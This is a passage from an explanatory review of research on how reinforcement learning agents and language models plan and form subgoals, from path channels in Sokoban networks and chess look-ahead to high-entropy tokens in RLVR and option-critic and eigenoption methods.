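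In the DRC, some chains of arrows grew from a box towards a target, others grew backwards from a target, and several grew at the same time. The researchers therefore describe the process as parallel bidirectional search. Searching from both ends mainly saves time in a network that updates all squares at once, because two chains growing one square per update meet in half as many updates as one chain needs to cover the whole distance. Monte Carlo tree search, the usual planning method in game-playing systems, instead tries out sequences of moves forward from the current position.

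This comparison rested on examples. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues instead concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and picking the best. They found no probe that could read the value of a plan, and the thinking time a level required did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it.

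### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, manually inspected the 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study and found that much of the plan can be read without a probe. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will at some point move right.

| Type of channel | Number | Content |
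|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where boxes will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three types make up the 59 path channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then moves to a short-term one.

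To test these labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and recomputed the channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing only 37 of the path channels, chosen at random, still lowered it by 41.3%. The board was fully visible throughout, so the agent was relying on results carried over from earlier steps as well as the current board.

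They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% using the earlier probes. The probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the route. Editing the next-action channels worked about 99% of the time, as expected for channels so close to the output.

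The weights between the channels show how the route forms:

1. **Starting.** Kernels that read the board place short path segments next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. **Extending.** Other kernels copy a high value to the next square in the same direction, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker kernels let the path turn, so it tends to go straight until something blocks it.
3. **Stopping.** Walls and targets add negative values that keep the path from running on.
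4. **Dropping dead ends.** The extension kernels also spread negative values. When a path hits a wall, the negative value travels back along it and weakens it, which lets another path grow from an earlier junction.
5. **Choosing.** Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so the strongest one wins.

In one level, a path growing back from the target took the wrong branch at a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative values spread back from the wall, the path dissolved and the other branch connected with the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network drew its route through the wall. They repeated this test on cases, taken from 512 levels, where a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Removing the negative value preserved the path in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term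 ones, where negative values also have other uses. In a separate level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

The network evaluates routes crudely. It normally finds short routes because they connect first, and it does not appear to count their length. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partial routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one still two, it chose the shorter one. The paper describes the strength of a route as similar to a value function, and the network as a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Competition between routes meets part of the 2024 definition of search, but a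 route's strength is a poor guide to the reward it would bring.

The account also led to a successful prediction. After researchers replaced the network's final layers, which accept only the original board size, it could solve simple zigzag levels of up to 15 × 15 squares. On larger boards, the path faded before it reached the other end. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the path by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 × 25, although a larger multiplier could make the activations chaotic.

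No single number measures how much of the agent's behaviour this account explains. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activity from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. Their predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.66 for box channels and 0.51 for agent channels. With the objects alone, the correlation was below 0.2 for every channel. The account does not explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Nor does it explain why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen route for no good reason.

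### Plan, option or reflex

Each of these experiments counts against a different alternative to a plan.

| Alternative explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The probe works out the route from the board by itself | Probes do far worse on the raw board, and some individual channels show the route without a probe |
| The activations match later moves but do not affect them | Editing them changes the route or the next move |
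| The agent reacts to each board with a fixed response | Extra ticks on an unchanged board improve its play, and erasing stored paths harms it |
| The agent starts a routine and runs it to the end | It usually returns to a better route once researchers stop editing its memory |

The last row comes from the 2024 study and counts against options under call-and-return execution, but not against options that the agent can interrupt.

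A plan also differs from an option in that it lays out what to do in one situation, while an agent can reuse an option in many. A plan can consist of options or of single actions. The Sokoban plan is a map of single moves, one direction per square, and none of the channels that researchers have labelled represents "take this box to that target" as one unit. The network clearly represents long stretches of future behaviour, but this is stronger evidence for planning than for temporal abstraction. If the network does represent multi-move units, they may lie in the unexplained switching between boxes. One could look for an activation that, when changed, makes the agent abandon one box and carry out all the pushes for another.

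### How far the finding reaches

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more DRC networks that they trained from different random starting weights. The Bush study and the two Taufeeque studies agree, but they are not fully independent because Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a convolutional network without memory between moves and in a DRC playing a simplified version of Pac-Man.

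All these networks keep the layout of the board in their activations, and both games use a grid where each move affects only nearby squares. This makes it easy for a network to store a plan as a map and for researchers to find it. An ordinary LSTM might store a plan in a form that square-by-square probes would miss, but it doesn't improve with extra thinking time, which would have been a sign of planning. Bush and colleagues say it remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

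Their experiment is now also used to evaluate automated research. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes grading criteria for a study of this kind. One criterion is that an intervention must steer an agent from its usual short plan to a longer one.

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in an environment where the agent sees much less. Their ForageWorld is a 96 × 96 grid with food, water and predators, and the agent sees only a 9 × 11 area of it. PPO agents with a recurrent network first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred places with more prey and fewer past encounters with predators. A linear decoder applied to the network's memory could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance.

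The researchers call this implicit planning, but the evidence is much weaker than for Sokoban. Many of their agents were also trained to predict their own current position. Without this extra training, the decoder did no better than chance, so reward alone did not produce the representation. An agent's present position and its habits, such as regularly returning to the starting point, may also be enough to predict roughly where it will be later. The decoding results do not show that the agent uses a representation of its future position to choose its actions.

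### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess provides better evidence from outside Sokoban. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network is a transformer, with components called attention heads that pass information between the 64 squares of the board. The full engine also runs a tree search, but the researchers switched it off, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single pass through the network's 15 layers.

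The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In each one, they looked for signs of the third move, the one the player makes after the opponent's reply. They made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then copied the resulting activations, one square at a time, into the network's pass on the original board. Replacing the activations on the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among unrelated squares averaged 0.55. One attention head often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. A simple probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

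*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, though look-ahead to the seventh was barely detectable. The results depended heavily on the type of position. Cruz also found signs that the network considers alternative lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

These results show that a network can look ahead without a recurrent memory and in a game other than Sokoban. But Leela learned to imitate moves chosen by a tree search, so its training examples already contained the results of explicit look-ahead, while the DRC learned from reward alone.

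Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then showed that a network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They read off the move Leela would have chosen after each layer and found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the solution but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed similar but somewhat smaller effects on these puzzles, so look-ahead was still working. The later layers favoured safer moves, but 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. Shifting the activations near the end of the network to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

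The DRC's decoded routes do not always match its later moves either. Some mismatches could be overrides of the same kind, but they could also be probe errors or later improvements to the plan. An F1 score does not distinguish between these causes.

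## Testing for subgoals inside sequence models

The plans that researchers have found in Sokoban networks consist of single moves. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) looked for a larger unit, the subgoal that an agent keeps over many actions. Their networks are sequence models, which predict what comes next from a record of what has happened so far, as language models do with text. The team trained them to predict the actions of expert agents without giving them the experts' goals.

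### Predicting agents with hidden goals

The experts had to visit coloured cells in a set order while avoiding walls, and stepping on a wrong colour ended the episode. One environment was a 7 × 7 grid world with eight colours. Each of its four subgoals was to visit a fixed pair of colours, one after the other. In the other environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant crossed a 4 × 4 grid by turning its eight joints. This grid had four colours, and each was a subgoal.

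The researchers trained a transformer on the grid world and a state-space model, a type of recurrent network, on the ant. The training records contained observations and actions, but no rewards or goals. The models also learned to predict the next observation.

Every training task chained three subgoals, while the test task chained six in the grid world and four for the ant. No transition between subgoals in the test tasks appeared in any training task, so a model that only reproduced familiar sequences would fail. Each environment had just one test task, although the positions of the colours and walls changed every episode.

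### Reading and setting the subgoal

The researchers first used linear probes to read the current subgoal from the transformer's activations. The probes gave the correct subgoal more probability as the agent's movements made it clearer. Their accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with about 25% for guessing. Even an ideal observer would make mistakes early in the agent's path, because the first steps towards red may also lead towards green.

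To test whether the model could act on a subgoal, they changed its activations:

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

Here e is the list of 256 activations that one layer passes to the next, and U is a table of learned weights that the paper calls a controller. The researchers trained one controller per subgoal to make the model predict the actions of experts pursuing that subgoal, without changing the model's own weights. They then turned on the controllers in the order each test task required, using the true subgoal labels to time each switch. The models had a high success rate on these longer, unfamiliar tasks.

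Training gave the controllers some information about the subgoals, but a single linear change could hardly steer an agent around randomly placed walls, so the later layers must do much of the steering. This would also explain why the controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could decode the subgoal up to the last layer. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that turning a subgoal into an action takes several layers. If the middle layers represent "go to blue", the later ones can combine this with the agent's position and the walls to produce "left". The last layer may still contain "blue", but a controller placed there would have to compute the action itself, because no layers remain to turn a change from blue to red into a different move.

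### Finding subgoals without labels

The researchers next built a metacontroller, an additional network that learns when to switch controllers and which one to use, without seeing any subgoal labels. It works with a frozen base model, whose weights no longer change:

1. The base model processes a complete recorded episode, and the metacontroller summarises the resulting activations.
2. At each step, an encoder uses this summary to propose a code of eight numbers, z̃. It draws them from a normal distribution whose mean and spread it chooses.
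3. A switching unit, which sees only the past, outputs a number β between 0 and 1. The code in use becomes z = βz̃ + (1 − β)z_previous, so β = 0 keeps the old code and β = 1 replaces it.
4. A decoder turns the code into a controller U, which changes the base model's activations at mid-depth.
5. Training rewards accurate predictions of the expert's next action and penalises proposals whose distribution differs from a standard normal one.

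The encoder needs the whole episode as input because the expert's later moves reveal what the earlier ones were for. The penalty encourages the metacontroller to keep a code for many steps because it penalizes proposals that carry information about the subgoal. While the metacontroller keeps the old code, the encoder avoids the penalty by making an uninformative proposal, which the switching unit does not use.

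After training, β was close to 0 most of the time and jumped to nearly 1 when the expert changed subgoals. In the example episodes, these jumps matched the subgoal changes almost perfectly, although the training objective did not directly require β to be close to 0 or 1. In the terminology of options, the code selects a policy and the switching unit determines when that policy stops.

The codes were less reliable than the timing. The researchers collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a certain colour, then inserted them in new situations. Inserting a "go to blue" code at step 30 raised the rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%. For a move between two colours that never followed each other in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. Most attempts still failed, though the codes were randomly sampled, which probably weakened the effect.

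A further experiment varied the strength of the penalty. With a frozen base model, there was a range in which slightly more information in the codes greatly improved the predictions and the switches matched the subgoals. This range disappeared when the base model was trained together with the metacontroller. For most penalty strengths, the metacontroller switched once at the start and kept the same code throughout. This suggests that learning to predict actions had already organised the base model's activations around subgoals. The experiment tested only one base model per environment, and the researchers judged by eye whether the switches matched the subgoals.

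### Exploring with codes instead of actions

Internal RL uses the codes to learn a new task from reward. A new policy replaces the encoder, because the encoder uses future steps that are not available while the agent is acting. The policy takes the base model's activations as input and selects a code. The base model then acts under the resulting controller until β passes a threshold, when the policy selects another code. The policy's decision problem is therefore a semi-Markov decision process, as it is for an agent with options.

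The agent earned a reward of 1 only for completing the whole test task. Sampling actions one at a time from the pretrained model succeeded about once in a million attempts. In the grid world, if every code led reliably to one of the four subgoals, random choices would produce the right sequence of six subgoals once in 4⁶, or 4,096, attempts.

Ordinary fine-tuning used a method related to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each attempt's reward with the average of its batch. If every attempt in a batch gets no reward, all the differences are zero and the agent learns nothing.

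| Method | What the agent chooses | Result within a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal RL | Codes that last until the next switch | High success rate |
| Ordinary RL fine-tuning | Single actions | Failed to learn |
| Internal RL with a forced switch at every step | A new code each step | Higher success at first, but failed to learn |
| Internal RL with a jointly trained base model | Codes | Stayed close to zero |
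| CompILE | Codes learned without using the base model's activations | Stayed close to zero |

CompILE is an earlier method that divides recorded behaviour into segments and learns a code for each. The Google team adapted it to their own architecture, so the result may not reflect what the original could do. They ran each method 30 times and chose its settings by its performance on the test task. For the ant, the experts completed only 70% of the test episodes, and the team divided the success rates by that figure, so a score of 100% would mean matching the experts.

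The version that switched at every step sometimes succeeded early in training but could not learn from those successes, so good exploration alone was not enough. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this failure to credit assignment, the problem of working out which choices earned a reward. When an agent learns from single actions, every action adds noise to the update. If it instead chooses six codes in an episode, it has to assign credit to only six choices, however many steps the episode takes.

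### Subgoals in the data and in the model

The researchers built every task from subgoals, and the experts pursued them one at a time. Representing the current subgoal helps a model predict this behaviour, so it is unsurprising that such a representation develops. The experiments cannot show whether similar representations would develop in models trained on tasks without clear divisions.

The base models also learned by imitation before they received any reward. Predicting other agents requires inferring their goals, which an agent trained only on its own reward may not need to do, so these results do not carry over directly to a DQN or the Sokoban networks. In addition, the stopping rule is part of the added metacontroller, so the base model could be updating its estimate of the subgoal at every step without committing to one.

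The base models developed usable subgoal representations even when the experts in the training data sometimes moved at random, but the metacontroller needed nearly optimal demonstrations. Some models failed to develop the representation when training gave very little weight to predicting the next observation, though the researchers suspect this is peculiar to their environment. They also caution that internal RL's advantage was found in a controlled setting and needs testing on larger models and tasks.

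### Decisive tokens in language models

Many language models also learn first by imitating human text and then from reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes out its reasoning on a problem, often a mathematical one, and a program checks the answer. Each action is a token, which is a word or part of a word. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, whether that token determined the approach or just completed a word. Researchers have therefore asked whether a few tokens matter much more than the rest.

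Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, looked for such tokens using entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities is 0 if one token is certain and about 0.69 if two are equally likely. Of more than a million tokens written by Qwen3-8B, over half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had one above 0.672. Words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose" had some of the highest average entropies, while word endings and parts of formulas had some of the lowest. Making the model's choices more random at high-entropy positions did much less harm than doing so elsewhere, and moderate increases in randomness at those positions improved its scores.

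They then trained models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, computing the updates from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
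| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |

Training the 8B model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy substantially lowered its performance. The largest gain from training on the high-entropy tokens amounts to about three more problems solved on a 30-problem AIME set. The average gain over six benchmarks was 4.1 points for the largest model and 0.5 for the smallest. A Llama model also improved, but it scored so low with either method that the researchers call the result less convincing. The experiment shows that updates from the high-entropy tokens are enough for training, but they change weights that the model uses for all its tokens.

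### What high entropy measures

Entropy can be high because the model is choosing between approaches or merely between phrasings. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate the two with an exact formula. Let s be the probability that the next token is a connective or formatting:

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H_{\text{connective}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{content}}$$

The entropy at a position is the uncertainty about which type of token comes next, plus the uncertainty within each type weighted by that type's probability. Suppose a connective comes next with probability 0.5, four connectives are equally likely, and the content token is certain if no connective appears. The entropy is then 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39 + 0, or about 1.39 nats. A position where the model splits its probability equally between two numerical answers has an entropy of only 0.69, so a ranking by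 entropy puts the choice of wording above the choice of answer.

Papamichalis and Ruane found that connectives and formatting accounted for 26% to 41% of the positions where next-token uncertainty was highest in models trained on mathematics or on another model's reasoning. But connectives can affect the reasoning that follows. In one model, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token, slightly more than a coin flip. They tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters. In their training experiments, encouraging uncertainty about content rather than overall uncertainty had no reliable benefit, but the small models they trained solved so few problems that there was little reward to learn from.

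*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the top 1% of tokens by entropy were mostly formatting or terms such as "sqrt" and "times". Words such as "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" were common among the tokens the model had given the lowest probability. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) treats entropy and probability as complementary measures and combines them. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) trains on all tokens but constrains high- and low-entropy tokens differently.

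A more direct method is to replace a token and see how the continuation changes. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) generates several continuations from each alternative token, because a choice between near-equivalents such as "company" and "company's" can have high entropy without being a real fork. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) similarly warns that rankings of token importance may be only correlational, and tests groups of tokens by training on them selectively.

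### Swapping tokens between two models

In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) swapped tokens between a base model and the same model after RLVR. They compared the two models' next-token probabilities at each position. The probabilities were almost the same at more than 83% of positions with DAPO, and at more than 98% with SimpleRL, a more conservative training recipe.

They then let one model write the response, but drew the next token from the other wherever the two differed by more than a threshold. The results for Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024 were:

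| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL model | 3.9% | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL model | Base model | 5% | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO model | 7.8% | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO model | Base model | 10.1% | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

The method guarantees some recovery, because swapping at every point of disagreement would reproduce the other model exactly, so the informative result is the small number of swaps needed. Even so, 7.8% of a DAPO-guided response came to about 280 tokens, and accuracy rose gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token decided the outcome. The procedure also used the trained model throughout to find where to swap.

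The results also qualify the entropy account, because DAPO changed some choices the base model had been confident about, so the decisive positions were not always uncertain. The same word could matter in one place and not in another. Many of the base model's substitutes looked just as reasonable to a human reader but led to worse answers. The experiment supports the existence of critical moments, but a critical moment can be a single action and need not begin a longer unit of behaviour.

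### Planning phrases

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for longer units by collecting phrases of three to five words from successful solutions. They grouped phrases with similar meanings and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted tokens in the phrases in those groups, such as "let's try a different approach", as planning and all other tokens as execution.

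In most of the eight models studied, training first made execution tokens more predictable. The variety of planning phrases then grew, along with accuracy and response length. The researchers interpret this as a shift from learning procedures to learning strategy. The first phase was short or absent in stronger models. Errors that GPT-4o classified as strategic also fell more than other errors. But longer responses have room for more kinds of phrases, so the growing variety does not show that better planning raised the scores.

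Their training method, HICRA, tests the idea more directly by changing the advantage A of each planning token to A + 0.2|A|. An advantage of 0.5 becomes 0.6, and one of −0.5 becomes −0.4. On Qwen3-4B-Base, HICRA scored 31.0% on AIME 2024 and 27.6% on AIME 2025, compared with 24.9% and 23.8% for GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised scores on four of six benchmarks and lowered them on two.

HICRA always adds a positive amount for planning phrases, so it encourages them even when they appear equally often in good and bad responses. The gains might therefore come from using these phrases more often rather than from choosing better strategies. The main comparisons were with GRPO and with an entropy bonus on all tokens. Giving the same boost to an equally large set of other tokens would test whether the gains are specific to planning phrases.

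Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens, which is consistent with the criticism that entropy alone is a poor guide to strategy. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) presents the study as evidence that hierarchical structure can emerge from reinforcement learning. It discusses the study alongside work by Tan and colleagues, who found that early layers tend to explore while later ones refine.

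When a language model writes "let's try a different approach", the tokens that follow could result from one decision or from many separate decisions that agree, as with digging in Breakout. Researchers could test this by changing the model's activations while leaving the written text the same. Kobayashi and colleagues propose applying their metacontroller to language-model reasoning next, and it could be used to make such changes.

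## Training agents with and without options

Researchers can also build options into an agent and compare it with an agent that has none. This comparison can show how temporal abstraction affects learning, but not whether an ordinary agent develops options by itself, because the designers supply the mechanism for them. Many agents with options also have extra networks, extra rewards and a different way of exploring, so researchers cannot tell from a higher score alone which change helped.

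Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, is a common test. The player explores rooms full of ladders, ropes and skulls, and needs keys to open doors. Picking up the first key earns the first reward, but it takes about 70 correct decisions. An agent acting at random almost never gets that far, so it has nothing to learn from, and the basic DQN scores 0.

### Three early designs

In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) supplied the subgoals by hand, using an object detector they built for the game. Their agent, h-DQN, consists of two DQNs, a meta-controller and a controller. The meta-controller takes the screen as input and picks a goal, such as the key or a ladder. The controller receives the same screen with the goal's location marked, and chooses single actions until it reaches the goal or the episode ends. The controller receives an internal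 reward for reaching the goal, while the meta-controller learns from the points the game awards along the way.

After about 4.3 million training steps, h-DQN regularly fetched the key and opened a door, scoring around 400 points an episode. The best earlier system that Kulkarni and colleagues cite averaged 4.16 points. But h-DQN also had a detector that picked out objects that might matter, and an internal reward for reaching them. A single DQN with the same detector and rewards would have been a fairer comparison.

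They also tested a version without neural networks on a row of six states. The agent starts in state 2, and the episode ends when it reaches state 1, with a reward of 1 if it has visited state 6 and 0.01 if it has not. A move to the right succeeds half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. An agent that always tries to go right until it reaches state 6 gets there in one episode out of five, for an average reward of about 0.21. Q-learning learned to go straight to state 1 for a reward of 0.01. The hierarchical agent, which could choose any state as a goal, averaged about 0.13.

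*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) replaced hand-picked goals with learned ones. A manager network represents the situation as a list of numbers called the latent state and outputs a direction in which that state should move. A worker network chooses single actions and receives an internal reward for moving the latent state in that direction. The reward uses the cosine similarity between the manager's direction and the state's change, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the manager outputs (1, 0) and the state changes by (3, 4), the similarity is 0.6.

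The manager learns from the task reward. Klissarov and colleagues give its update as

$$\nabla\, d_{\cos}(s_{t+c}-s_t,\; g_t)\,\big(Q(s_t,g_t)-V(s_t)\big)$$

Here g is the manager's goal, c is the number of steps it looks ahead, and d_cos is the cosine similarity. If the next c steps go better than expected, the manager's goal shifts towards the direction in which the state moved. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions as goals because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many places. They tested the design on a water maze and Atari games, according to Yuxi Li's survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

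*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) describes a way to train options without separate goals. The designer chooses only the number of options, and the agent learns their policies and stopping rules from the task reward. When the goal in the four-room grid changed position after 1,000 episodes, the agent with options recovered faster than two agents without them. Its options tended to stop near the doorways, although nobody had marked these as subgoals. On Atari, an agent with eight options beat the original DQN in three of four games. When an agent had only two options in Seaquest, one specialised in moving up and the other in moving down.

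### Why learned options collapse

Option-critic adjusts each option's probability of stopping, β, according to the advantage of continuing:

$$\Delta\beta(s,o) \;\propto\; -\big(Q(s,o)-V(s)\big)$$

As in the interruption rule, Q(s, o) is the value of continuing with the current option and V(s) is the value of choosing again. If the agent always chooses the best option, V(s) is the highest of the option values, so the advantage, Q(s, o) − V(s), is never above zero. Training can then raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. Even a small estimation error that favours another option makes the current one more likely to stop. Eventually every option lasts one step, and the agent behaves like an ordinary agent without options.

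In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found that the average probability of stopping an option quickly rose to 100% on Atari. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that this happens because single actions can already solve any MDP, so an agent that learns only to maximise reward has no lasting need for options.

The same rule can produce an option that never ends. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains that the update makes an option last longer when it is worth more than V(s), the expected value of a new choice. Suppose two options are worth 5 and 4, and the agent picks between them at random. V(s) is then 4.5, and the better option has an advantage of 0.5. If it is better in every state, its probability of stopping falls everywhere. It also runs more often, which gives its policy more experience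 to learn from. The task reward does not prevent this, because one option's policy can solve the whole task.

Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinking by adding a margin of 0.01 to the advantage. If the current option is worth 5.000 and the best alternative 5.005, the margin raises the advantage from −0.005 to 0.005, so the option becomes less likely to stop. Harb and colleagues derived a similar margin from a deliberation cost η, a penalty the agent receives whenever it switches options. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. At γ = 0.99, this is η for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.11η for one with a 90% chance of continuing.

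With this cost, options in the maze game Amidar lasted for long stretches and ended at certain intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction. A cost of 0.02 also raised the final score from 512 to 880 in Amidar and from 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero. But the best cost varied between games, and one setting scored 0 in Hero. A large enough cost would make every option worth continuing, so options would again never end. The length of a learned option therefore partly depends on the cost the designer chose. Where options end is more informative, since nobody told the agent to end them at intersections.

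### Testing why hierarchy helps

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied separately the changes that most comparisons combine. Their four tasks required a simulated four-legged robot to walk through a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical agents did well, while non-hierarchical agents made almost no progress in 10 million training steps. The best hierarchical agent, HIRO, had a higher-level policy that set a target position every ten steps and a lower-level policy that earned reward for getting close to it.

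Hierarchy might help an agent learn from its experience or help it collect better experience. Either benefit could come from making choices that last longer or from choosing between more meaningful things, such as positions instead of forces on the robot's joints. The researchers ran three tests:

- **Separate time scales.** They varied the length of the higher-level choices separately for learning and for collecting experience. For learning, more than one step was crucial in two tasks, but further increases brought no consistent gain. Longer choices during exploration helped in three tasks, though the agent often made progress even without them.
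- **A shadow agent.** They trained an ordinary agent on a mixture of its own experience (70%) and that of the hierarchical agent (30%). When its updates added up rewards over three steps, it performed about as well as the hierarchical agent in three tasks and slightly worse in the fourth. An ordinary agent with multi-step rewards but only its own experience still failed.
- **Exploration without a higher-level policy.** One method switched at random between a policy for the task and a policy for reaching random positions. Another switched between five policies that all learned the task. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks, and usually did better when it kept the same policy for several steps.

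Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from better exploration, which is also how 10-step options helped the random walker in the 60-step corridor. They cite a 2008 study by Jong and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion in simpler environments, where experience replay accounted for most of the other gains.

The successful alternatives still kept one behaviour going for many steps, so the result is evidence against the need for a hierarchy but not against the need for temporally extended exploration. They also used several policies, and performance fell when the researchers merged these into one network. In all the hierarchies, each choice lasted a fixed number of steps and the designers specified the goals as positions. No experiment tested transfer to new tasks. Within those limits, the shadow agent's results show that an agent can learn a task using single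 actions even when finding the necessary experience required longer behaviour.

### Options from the shape of an environment

FeUdal networks and option-critic depend on the task reward, so they have little to learn from when rewards are rare. Laplacian options instead come from the pattern of moves between states. Imagine each state as a point on a graph, with a link between any two states that the agent can move between directly. Now give every state a number u(s) so that linked states have similar numbers. The cost of a numbering is

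$$\sum_{\text{links}} w_{ss'}\,\big(u(s)-u(s')\big)^2$$

where the weight w is larger for states with a stronger connection. Giving every state the same number costs nothing but reveals nothing. To exclude this case, we require the numbers to add up to zero and their squares to add up to 1. The cheapest numbering that remains is the slowest-varying one.

This numbering is an eigenvector of the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, where W is the matrix of link weights and D is the diagonal matrix of each state's total link weight. Multiplying an eigenvector u by L only rescales it, so Lu = λu, and the scale factor λ equals the cost. The constant numbering has λ = 0. The next eigenvector varies most slowly of the rest, and later ones vary faster and show finer structure.

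Suppose there are two rooms with three spots each. The agent can move directly between any two spots in the same room, and a door connects C to D. With all weights equal to 1, the slowest-varying eigenvector is:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | Left | Left | Left | Right | Right | Right |
| u | −0.465 | −0.465 | −0.261 | 0.261 | 0.465 | 0.465 |

The numbers change little within a room but jump at the door because only one link connects the rooms. The calculation uses only the links, with no information about rooms, doors or rewards.

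Rewarding the agent with u(s′) − u(s) for each move turns the numbering into an option. Going from A through C and D to E gives a total reward of about 0.204 + 0.522 + 0.204 = 0.93. Wandering around the left room and returning to A gives a total of zero because the gains and losses cancel. The best policy is therefore to go through the door and stop at E or F, where no further gain is available. Reversing the sign of the reward gives a second option that returns the agent to the left room. Options of this kind are called eigenoptions. In the 60-step corridor, the slowest numbering rises steadily from one end to the other, so its two options take the agent to opposite ends.

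The graph includes only places the agent has visited, so an agent learning from scratch has to repeatedly explore, learn a numbering, train options on it and use them to explore further. In Atari, the agent cannot list every state, so a neural network estimates the number for each screen. Researchers call this estimated function an eigenfunction.

### Eigenoptions and credit assignment

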